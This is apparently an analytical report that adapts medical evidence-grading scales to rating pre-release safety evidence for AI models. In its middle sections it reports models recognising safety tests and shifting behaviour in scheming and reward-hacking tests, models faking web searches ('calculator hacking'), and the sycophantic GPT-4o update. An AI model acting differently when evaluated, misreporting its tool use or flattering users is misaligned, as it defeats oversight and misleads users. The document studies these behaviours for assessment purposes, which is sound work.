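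| Scale | Migraine relief | Serious liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | High certainty of an important benefit | Low certainty of an important increase |
| ICER | P/I, for both outcomes together | P/I, for both outcomes together |
| IQWiG | Indication of greater benefit | No conclusion |

The GRADE ratings show that the doubt is about the liver and that the benefit is well supported, but they don't show that the high rating comes from a trial nobody has repeated, or whether the tablet is worth taking overall. ICER's letter is more useful for an insurer that has to make one decision, but it doesn't show the source of the doubt. The same P/I could describe a tablet with a perfect safety record and a doubtful benefit.

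The IQWiG conclusion shows that there was no second trial, but it doesn't show the possible liver problem. It would be the same if the trial had found three cases against one, found one against one, or not recorded liver injuries at all. A patient would surely want to know which of these had happened.

GRADE is the best of the three for a public statement about an AI model's safety, since a good result for one harm can't make up for missing evidence on another. IQWiG's caution about single studies is worth adding, because a developer's simulation may be the only study of its kind for a new model. Readers should know if nobody else has repeated it.

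### How well the scales perform

A grading scale is of little use if two careful people reach different ratings from the same evidence. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested GRADE's consistency with 10 students of health research methods and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After training, each participant judged the evidence for 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group members. With three or four raters, it was between 0.74 and 0.84. Asking pairs to agree on a joint rating did not improve reliability further.

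The experts' impressions were no more consistent than the students', so experience alone did not produce agreement. However, the study may somewhat overstate how much GRADE improved agreement. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's leading developers, co-wrote it, and the participants had already seen the same evidence once before they applied GRADE.

Agreement was weaker in *Applying the GRADE tool in systematic reviews*, in which two reviewers independently rated 51 outcomes from one review. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.44 for the overall rating, 0.84 for consistency, 0.41 for risk of bias and 0.18 for precision. One reviewer considered all the evidence direct, and the two agreed on directness for only 41% of the outcomes.

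This is a problem for rating AI models, because precision and directness are likely to be the hardest questions at release. Two reviewers could easily disagree about how much they can learn about a new model from a study of its predecessor. The Core GRADE rule for imprecision may help, since it's fairly easy to check whether an interval crosses a published threshold, but the series gives no such simple test for directness.

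Some disagreement comes from choices that GRADE leaves to its users. In one review, a single serious flaw put a trial in the high-risk group, while other reviews required two or three. Guyatt and colleagues consider one or two reasonable and more than that questionable, but they doubt that anyone will establish the right number. Other scales may produce higher agreement. In *CHIMERAS showed better inter-rater reliability and inter-consensus reliability than GRADE*, Wu, Chung and colleagues report such a result from a randomised comparison, but they too were testing a method they had developed.

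High agreement also doesn't mean that the ratings are correct. Two people trained in the same rules can make the same mistake.

ICER's past ratings show roughly how often reviewers remain uncertain about drugs. Piaskowski, Downen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, collected 420 ratings from 2017 to 2023 and classed 169 (40%) as uncertain, 128 (30%) as comparable and 123 (29%) as superior. The uncertain group is slightly too large, because it includes D ratings, which ICER gives only when it is highly certain that a drug is inferior. Cencora, a pharmaceutical services company, funded the study, and one author worked for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry body.

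The share of uncertain ratings rose from 37% in 2017–2019 to 47% in 2020–2023. Piaskowski and colleagues suggest that this may be because ICER assessed relatively more drugs for rare diseases, 49% of which had uncertain ratings, compared with 38% of other drugs. Their figures suggest that this explains only a small part of the rise. Drugs for rare diseases went from 15% to 31% of the total, which would have raised the uncertain share by only about 2 percentage points if the rates within each group had stayed the same.

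Even with the D ratings included, ICER was uncertain about strikingly many drugs, though the clinical evidence for most of them far exceeded the evidence available for an AI model on the day of its release. A developer could therefore give most of its safety claims a low rating without admitting to unusual carelessness, but if it rates nearly all of them high, it should have to explain how it obtained better evidence than drug companies usually do.

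### Whether the ratings are too subjective

All three scales involve judgement, so critics can reasonably ask whether the ratings reflect the evidence or the raters' own views. The Pacific Research Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, complains that ICER's matrix introduces "unknown subjectivity".

Ollendorf and Pearson describe two arthritis drugs. One works better but causes more fatigue and carries a risk of serious infection, while the other carries a small risk of serious liver disease. A committee could judge the second, safer drug comparable to, slightly better than or inferior to the first, depending on how it weighs these effects, and no numerical boundary would settle the question.

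They reply that a formula would still contain such value judgements but make them harder to see. They recommend that reviewers write down their reasons under each heading, so that people who disagree can see where they differ. Past ratings can then guide later ones, as earlier cases guide a court.

This is a good answer to the charge that the subjectivity is "unknown". A reader who knows that a P/I rating depends on an optimistic view of liver injury can dispute that view. Mustafa and colleagues' results also suggest that people who follow a structure disagree with each other much less than people who rely on their impressions.

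Requiring a reviewer to publish reasons is a weaker safeguard when the reviewer has something to gain. A manufacturer that wants Germany's health insurers to pay for a new drug submits its own account of the evidence, but IQWiG checks it and may reach a different conclusion. An AI developer that rates its own model has no such check unless it arranges one. It should at least publish enough detail for an outsider to repeat the rating. Otherwise the rating could make weak evidence look respectable. *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, a letter to the *BMJ*, makes this complaint about GRADE in medicine. Lack of time is a poor reason to omit the detail, since Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and Devane (2024) recommend full use of GRADE even in rapid reviews.

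### What "no harm shown" means

Assessors developed these scales mainly to find out whether treatments work. A strict standard of proof is cautious for that purpose, because a small or badly run trial will usually fail to prove a benefit, which counts against the manufacturer. The same standard can favour the manufacturer when applied to harms, because such a trial will usually fail to prove harm as well.

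Trials also tend to measure harms less carefully than benefits. IQWiG notes that researchers usually design a trial around a few outcomes chosen beforehand, most of them about effectiveness, and record side effects along the way. Asking about a specific side effect produces higher counts than asking patients generally how they feel, but researchers need the general questions to discover effects they didn't expect. Few studies set out to detect rare, serious harms. ICER therefore accepts good observational studies and patient registries as evidence on harms that are rare or take years to appear, even though it considers randomised trials less prone to bias.

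IQWiG distinguishes a lack of proof of harm from proof that there is no harm. To conclude that there is no harm, its assessors need a well-founded range of differences that are too small to matter. Similarly, under GRADE, reviewers can be highly certain that a treatment makes little or no difference only if the whole confidence interval lies between the thresholds for important benefit and important harm.

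The migraine trial could not have met this requirement even with a reassuring result. If each group had had one case of liver injury, the interval would have run from about 8 fewer to 8 more cases per 1,000, well beyond the threshold of 2. Reviewers could have written only that the new tablet may make little or no difference. A firmer statement at that rate of injury would have required about 4,000 people in each group instead of 600.

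A developer that says its model is safe is claiming an absence of harm, so the stricter requirement applies. The statement "Our tests found no encouragement of self-harm" supports Claim A only to the extent that the tests can rule out a rate above one conversation in a million.

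## Rating the evidence that exists before release

GRADE's starting levels apply to studies of treatments, so a reviewer has to adapt them before rating a red-teaming exercise or a simulation. Randomised trials start at high because they assign treatments at random, but a developer testing an AI model can also select conversations at random. A random sample of real conversations shows how people use the model, which prompts written or picked by a tester may not, since they reflect what the tester had in mind. It therefore seems reasonable to start evidence at high if people were randomly assigned to use the model or the conversations were randomly selected, and to start all other evidence at low.

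Random assignment supports claims about the difference a model makes, such as Claim C, while random selection supports claims about how often a model does something, such as Claim A.

| Evidence | What it measures | Starting level | Likeliest reason to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests | Replies to prompts that a tester wrote or picked | Low | The model recognises the test |
| Red-teaming | Whether a determined attacker can provoke a failure | Low | The attackers had too little time, skill or access |
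| Randomised trial with people | The difference the model makes to what people do | High | The trial used older models |
| Short product trial | Users' reactions over days or weeks | High with random assignment, otherwise low | Users' approval stands in for their welfare |
| Deployment simulation | Replies to a random sample of past conversations | High | People wrote the conversations to another model |
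| Predecessor's record | An earlier model's behaviour in real use | High for a random sample of its conversations, otherwise low | The models differ |

### Written tests and red-teaming

A written test is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the replies. It is easy to repeat, so it works well for comparing two models. However, it is a poor guide to how often a harm will occur, because testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble.

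*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, shows how far test results can differ from real use. OpenAI tests its models on prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. On these prompts, GPT-5.4 Thinking produced disallowed sexual content 6.7% of the time, compared with 0.11% in real use. It gave unsafe replies about self-harm 1.3% of the time, compared with about 0.004% in real use. The test rate was therefore about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and 350 times for self-harm, and nobody could have worked out either factor without data from real use.

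The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires tests to have "internal validity" and "external validity", which correspond roughly to a low risk of bias and little indirectness in GRADE. A developer can support internal validity by keeping test questions out of the training data, and external validity by documenting how the test setting differs from the real world. If a developer has done neither, a reviewer has good reason to rate the evidence below its starting level.

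One confirmed success by a red-teamer proves that the harm is possible, so that finding needs no confidence rating. A lack of successes is much weaker evidence of safety, and its value depends on how hard the attackers tried. Under the code, evaluation teams should be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model and should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code lists at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. If a developer reports that all attacks failed but doesn't say who attacked or for how long, a rating of "very low" is fair.

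Both methods remain necessary for severe harms that are too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

### Deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published the most thorough study so far of whether a developer can forecast a model's misbehaviour from past conversations. Williams and colleagues followed five steps:

1. They took a random sample of messages that users had sent to the current model. They kept the conversation up to each message and discarded the rest.
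2. They had the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. They searched the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
4. They fixed the list of misbehaviours and the instructions for an automated grader, then counted how often each one occurred. These rates were the forecast.
5. After release, they applied the same grader to real conversations and compared the results with the forecast.

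The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional reliance, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

Only the predictions for GPT-5.4 were true forecasts, because the researchers studied the earlier releases in retrospect. Even for GPT-5.4, they revised their method and registered new predictions after the release, though before they looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and the corrections made the simulation look less impressive.

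The simulation was good at predicting whether a harm would become more or less common. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's difficult prompts were right in 7 (54%). Much of the gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not predict any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7.

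Predicting exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have been 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would behave like the last one. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

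The simulation had smaller errors for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. Developers would most want warning of large changes, so the first result counts in the method's favour, but nobody knows before release which categories will change.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given 11.0, too low by a factor of 3. The forecast for encouragement of emotional reliance was also much too low, at 10.6 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 32.1.

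Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will write. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers used a language model to imitate the tools. When this model could consult the original session, the code, and records of past tool results, another model asked to identify the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the same as guessing.

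The automated search for new misbehaviour has a shorter record. Run in retrospect, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared. The team knew of no other new kind of misbehaviour in those releases, so this one case shows that the search can work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

Evidence from a simulation can start with a rating of high only for the kind of use the developer sampled. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let the company use their data. The results would be indirect evidence for a hospital that plans to use the model through the API with its own patient records.

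Outsiders can partly repeat such a study. Williams and colleagues also ran the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to detect a developer's forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten. An outside repeat would also partly address IQWiG's objection to relying on a single study.

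### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), the results will make it look safer than it is. Clinical trials have a similar risk of bias when patients know which drug they are taking.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, the first of which was to ask GPT-5.2 whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. Many of the real conversations it misclassified seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

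A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. The researchers therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. They looked for statements that it was in a safety test, and for any reasoning about how somebody would check or grade its work.

| Source of the transcripts | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about checking or grading |
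|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The awareness also seemed to affect what the model did. An automated monitor rated, from 0 to 100, how much reasoning about checking or grading influenced the model's behavior. The average was about 51 in the scheming tests and 73 in the reward-hacking tests, but below 0.1 in real conversations. The monitor could rate only the model's written reasoning, so it would have missed any awareness that didn't appear there.

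As with the primaquine trials, whether to lower a rating depends on the direction of the bias. Evaluation awareness will more often hide a harm than exaggerate it, so a reassuring result should usually drop one level if the model recognised that it was being tested. An alarming result can keep its rating unless the scenario was so artificial that the model may have treated it as a game.

Evaluation awareness also varies widely between tests. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in a safety test in 44% of transcripts from one sabotage test, but in none from several other scheming tests, so reviewers should ask for the figure for each test. They do not need to lower a simulation's rating by a level for evaluation awareness if the developer has shown, as OpenAI did, that the model reacts to simulated conversations much as it does to real ones.

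### A strong trial of outdated models

Randomised trials can measure what people manage to do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

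Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without AI. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

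Many people expected a larger effect because AI models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not notice when a model is wrong and may not know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching. A developer that relied on written tests would probably have overestimated this risk from the models of the time.

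The trial's evidence starts at high certainty because the researchers randomly assigned who got AI, registered the main outcome in advance, and had the samples assessed by people who did not know which group had produced them. It loses at least one level for imprecision because only nine people finished the core tasks, although the researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Certainty is therefore moderate at best for a claim about the models that the participants used.

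Most readers will want to know about models newer than the ones studied, which makes the evidence indirect. Guyatt and colleagues recommend asking how likely it is that a mismatch between the study and the claim would substantially change the result. If it is likely, reviewers lower the rating by one level, or sometimes by two. In medicine, differences between groups of patients rarely justify a lower rating, because most treatments have similar relative effects in different people. Differences in the treatment matter more often, and differences in the outcome matter most.

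For AI models, differences in the treatment may well be the most common problem, because the model itself keeps changing. The nearest medical example in Guyatt and colleagues is diabetes technology. Early glucose monitors lasted a few days, while later ones last weeks or months and can control an insulin pump. Guideline writers have had to choose between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them with a lower rating.

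Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added near the end. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 from its API in June 2026, four months after the paper came out. Newer models are more capable and users have had more practice, so the true effect is probably larger now. However, the models in the trial had their safety filters switched off, so the trial could overstate the help an ordinary user would get. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial would provide low certainty at best for a claim that a model released in December 2026 gives beginners little help, and very low certainty if the new model can do things in biology that the older ones could not.

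### Favourable signals that misled OpenAI

Developers often try out an update on a small share of users before releasing it to everyone. In an A/B test, users are normally assigned to the new or old version at random, so the evidence from the comparison can start with a rating of high. The developer may still be measuring a poor substitute for what it needs to know.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this led to a bad release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

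Before the release, OpenAI's written tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

In GRADE's terms, users' approval was a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the one that matters. Guyatt and colleagues discuss drugs for patients with kidney failure, whose disturbed calcium and phosphate can lead to fractures and heart attacks. If a trial measures only calcium and phosphate, reviewers lower its rating by two levels, because improving them may not prevent either outcome. Bone density predicts fractures better, so reviewers may lower the rating of a trial that measures it by only one level. Approval is more like calcium and phosphate than bone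 density, because people can enjoy flattery that harms them. Lowering the A/B test's rating by two levels would have made it low-certainty evidence about users' welfare.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably win it in the test too, whether or not it is good for anyone. A reviewer should therefore check whether the developer also trained the model on the outcome measure.

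The test was also short. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The expert testers were right to be uneasy, though any of the usual scales would have rated their unease as very weak evidence. Evidence with a low rating can't settle a question, but it may still be correct. When weak evidence points to a serious harm, a developer can often delay a release for a few days to run a proper test. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

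### From one model to the next

The predecessor's record is usually the largest body of evidence from real use, but it helps only if the new model behaves similarly. In Williams and colleagues' data on one family of models, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Misstatements about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, though the starting rate was so low that the size of the increase is uncertain.

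The inference is therefore safest when the predecessor's rate was far below the threshold. Suppose a company claims that a harm affects at most 100 conversations in 100,000. If the predecessor's rate was 5, the claim would still hold even if the rate tripled. If the predecessor's rate was 70, an ordinary increase could make the claim false.

Good evidence can also become less relevant when something changes. In 2020 and 2021, good trials showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. Then the omicron variant replaced the earlier viruses, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised it much less effectively. Guyatt and colleagues describe how a guideline panel concluded that the trials had become very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the drugs. An earlier AI model's good safety record may likewise be irrelevant to a new model that can remember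 past conversations or take actions the earlier one could not.

By default, the rating for the predecessor's record should probably drop one level for indirectness, or two levels if the new model has important new abilities or tools. A reviewer might not lower the rating if the old rate was many times below the threshold and the developer has explained in detail what it changed. Without that explanation, it is hard to avoid lowering the rating, since Guyatt and colleagues treat a poor description of the treatment as a reason to do so.

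A long chain of comparisons is a further problem, familiar to medical device regulators. Most new devices in the United States reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale and seldom needs a clinical trial. The older device may have reached the market in the same way.

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced these comparisons for 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. The median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with usable records, 52 went back to products sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a device was safe. Twelve of the 74 (16%) descended from meshes that manufacturers had since recalled for serious flaws in design or materials. Some of those meshes had been on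 sale for five years, long enough for other companies to base new products on them.

A new mesh based on a recalled one doesn't necessarily have the same flaw. RAPS (2023), a society for regulatory professionals, reports on a study of 35,176 devices cleared through 510(k) between 2003 and 2018. About 11% were later recalled for a moderate or high risk, but only 6.1% of these recalled devices had cited a device that was itself recalled. That figure doesn't include recalls further back in the chain of cited devices.

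Small changes can also add up to a device that hardly resembles the original. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes a metal hip implant that combined three features from different existing devices. Each feature had seemed safe in its original device, so the combination went on sale without a clinical trial. The manufacturer had to recall the implant because it shed metal particles.

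Something similar happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had tested several changes individually and found each beneficial, but it believes that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Gradual increases can also escape notice. Disallowed sexual content rose from 53 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 to 89 with GPT-5.2 and 110 with GPT-5.4, doubling in two releases even though the last increase looks modest.

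The EU's code places some limits on such chains. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't increase the risk. A developer whose model qualifies does not have to arrange tests by independent evaluators before release. A more capable flagship model will often score too high to qualify, so the exemption should mainly help smaller or cheaper models.

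A reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment. This appears to prevent long chains, because a model that skipped parts of the assessment could not serve as the next reference. However, the code also accepts models that were already on the market when it was published in July 2025, if the developer knows them well and has no reasonable grounds to consider their risks unacceptable. These models could end up with the same role as the meshes from before 1976.

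If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers a serious risk, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the full assessment. GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for about four months, so a developer could withdraw a model before the deadline for reassessing it.

### Rating Claims A and B so far

The evidence for Claim A is a simulation of 300,000 conversations, none of which contained a reply encouraging self-harm. This evidence starts with a rating of high because the conversations are a representative sample of real use and harmful replies can be counted without a comparison group.

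The rating then drops one level, to moderate, because users were writing to the predecessor and may write differently to the new model. OpenAI's results suggest that this matters. Its simulations forecast the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm to within a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but for GPT-5.2 the forecast was about a quarter of the actual rate. Dropping the rating two levels would be too harsh, because the replies come from the new model and the simulation measures the outcome named in the claim. The company has yet to consider imprecision, which here means whether 300,000 conversations are enough for a threshold of one in a million.

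The evidence for Claim B, about emotional dependence after 12 months, starts at a rating of low because the company followed a group of the predecessor's users and did not randomly assign people to use the model. People who agree to months of questionnaires may also differ from those who don't. The lack of a comparison group is again no reason to lower the rating, because nobody can depend on a chatbot they don't use. The reviewer still has to consider the 200 people who dropped out, and to make a single judgment about indirectness that covers both the older model and the six-month follow-up.

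A deployment simulation would provide little evidence for Claim B. It could count replies that encourage emotional reliance, but these are only a surrogate for dependence in users, and OpenAI's forecast for this category was too low by a factor of three.

Claim C has no evidence to rate. Guyatt and colleagues warn that guideline writers sometimes conclude that no evidence exists because they looked only for studies that match their question exactly. Before leaving the rating blank, the company should search for studies of people who use other chatbots. Such studies might provide only very low-certainty evidence, but that would be better than none.

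## Lowering the rating for missing data

The follow-up for Claim B began with 1,000 users of the predecessor model and ended with 800. Nobody knows how many of the other 200 had become emotionally dependent. Nobody has used the new model for a year either, and nobody has compared users with non-users for Claim C. These gaps have different causes, so a reviewer who treated them all alike would be too harsh on some developers and much too lenient with others.

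### Why data are missing

| Cause | Example | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet possible | A year of use of a model released today | A limit |
| Possible but not collected | For Claim C, a comparison of the predecessor's users with similar non-users | A limit, and the claim stays in the published statement |
| Collected but withheld | A study of dependence that the developer ran and kept to itself | A penalty |
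| Lost during a study | The 200 users who dropped out of the follow-up for Claim B | A reduction that depends on the size of the loss |

A limit keeps the rating from rising above what the available evidence supports, but the reviewer takes nothing off for the developer's conduct. A penalty lowers the rating below what the published evidence would otherwise justify.

Withheld results should lower the rating because they are likely to be worse than the published ones. A favourable result is good advertising, so a developer that has one will usually publish it. In the antidepressant trials, for example, most unfavourable results went unpublished.

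When data are missing because nobody could have collected them yet, the gap should limit how high the confidence rating can go, without any further penalty. Even the most careful developer lacks these data, so a reader can't infer anything about a developer from the gap, and a penalty wouldn't produce the data any sooner. The limit is still needed because without it, a company could claim high certainty about the next twelve months based on a week of tests.

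Developers will prefer this explanation to the others, so a reviewer should check it. If the predecessor had been available for 14 months, a year-long study of its users was possible, and the company chose not to run one.

Data that a developer could have collected but didn't are the hardest case. The company may have lacked time or money, or it may have been afraid of what a study would find, and outsiders can rarely tell which. There is often no rating to lower, as with Claim C, which has no evidence. The company should still keep Claim C in its statement and add that it could have made the comparison with the predecessor's users but didn't. Dropping the claim is tempting because it would hide the gap.

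Losing participants during a study is different again because nobody chooses it, although a company can reduce these losses with reminders and payments. The effect depends on how many people are missing and how much they might differ from those who remain.

### Rules that assessors already use

IQWiG treats withheld data differently from data that never existed. Its assessors search study registries for unpublished trials and ask manufacturers for the full reports. If a manufacturer withholds the report of a study that is of more than minor relevance, IQWiG usually draws no overall conclusion about the drug and credits it with no advantage. If nobody wrote a full report, the consequences depend on how relevant the study is and how much information is missing.

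Refusing to credit an advantage is the more useful half of this rule for AI safety. A developer might be content for assessors to draw no conclusion about a harm, because many readers would take that as good news, but it would be less happy if they refused to credit its claim that the model is safe.

However, the rule relies on the registries, which let IQWiG find out that a trial took place and ask for the missing report. AI developers don't generally register their safety tests in advance, so an outsider may never learn that a result is missing.

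GRADE is milder but easier to use without a registry, because reviewers can lower a rating when they only suspect publication bias. Losing participants during a study counts as a risk of bias and can also lower the rating by a level.

The strictest rule comes from a proposal for AI. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a procedure in which outside experts interview the people who build, run and use a system, inspect its data, code and documents, and give it one of four ratings:

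1. The assessors did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
2. They had enough access, and the system falls short of basic industry expectations.
3. It meets basic expectations, but the assessors lack evidence that it meets best practice.
4. It meets best practice.

The procedure covers a system from the decision to build it through monitoring after deployment. The report template divides this period into five stages and 41 subcategories. If the assessors can't rate a subcategory because they lack access, both the stage and the entire system get the lowest rating. Lack of access to a single file could therefore give a system a lower rating than a system the assessors know to be substandard.

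A strength of this rule is that a company can never improve its rating by refusing access. But a buyer who saw only a rating of 1 would probably think the system was worse than one rated 2, when the assessors don't know whether it is. Financial auditors, whose language Kim and colleagues borrow, give an adverse opinion when they find that accounts are seriously wrong, but decline to give an opinion when they can't get enough evidence.

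As worded, the rule applies only to a lack of access, so it needn't affect a stage that hasn't happened yet, such as monitoring, for a tool still in testing. Kim and colleagues have tried the procedure on a tool for labelling business documents and another for allocating housing assistance, and they describe the evidence that the procedure works as exploratory. Neither tool resembles a general-purpose chatbot, and the developer of such a chatbot might well refuse to take part if a single refusal of access could bring the lowest rating.

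### How ratings of AI companies treat silence

Several groups already rate AI companies from the outside, and each has had to decide what to do when a company discloses nothing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, giving no credit for an indicator unless a company disclosed enough about it. This rule is right for an index of transparency, but the scores don't measure safety. Although IBM scored 95 and Anthropic was in a middle group that averaged 36, this doesn't show that IBM's models are less likely to harm their users. The index is more useful for finding gaps in disclosure. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. A reviewer would need the information about use and its effects for Claims B and C.

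*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks on 65 criteria. A policy got 0% for any criterion it didn't mention. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

Stelling and colleagues read only the companies' policies, so these scores don't measure what the companies do in practice. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the researchers would not assume that it still did this unless its current policy mentioned it. They argue that companies should document such practices publicly, so a low score is a fair assessment of the policy. They also accept that their method may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less. For instance, xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok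 4 without a model card. They think outsiders need independent auditing to tell whether a company does more or less than it has written down.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has no fixed rule for missing data. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies and let them decide how to weigh it. It had also sent each company a survey about matters that are seldom public, such as whistleblowing policies and the use of unreleased models inside the company. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't reply.

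Three of those four received the only failing grades, but these may have had causes other than the failure to reply. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its model had produced sexual images of minors, and Mistral and DeepSeek did badly on safety benchmarks. Alibaba Cloud, which also didn't reply, scored 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3, almost the same as Z.ai, which did reply and got 0.88.

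The experts also disagreed about how to interpret missing information on governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Treating the lack of reports as mildly reassuring is risky, because it may result from the lack of a whistleblowing channel. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

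The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), was stricter about missing safety policies. It reports that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received failing marks because they had not published one, although Z.ai's grade was a D-minus and reviewers gave it some credit for investing in a safety team. Marking down a missing policy is easier to defend than marking down a missing survey answer, because a policy is partly meant to let outsiders hold the company to it.

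### Whether to penalise silence

Suppose a company has run two studies of dependence, each with 800 users. One found 16 dependent users (2%) and the other found 40 (5%). If the company publishes both, the pooled rate is 56 out of 1,600, or 3.5%, which is above the threshold in Claim B. If it publishes only the favourable study, the rate is 2% and the claim appears to hold.

Without a penalty, the company does better by hiding the unfavourable study. Under IQWiG's rule, if somebody found out the study existed, the company would get no credit for the claim whether it published the study or hid it, so it would gain nothing by hiding it. Developers could make hidden studies easier to discover by publishing a list of their planned safety studies before seeing any results.

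Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when they know they will be scored. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Much of what they had previously left out was therefore information they had and could have published.

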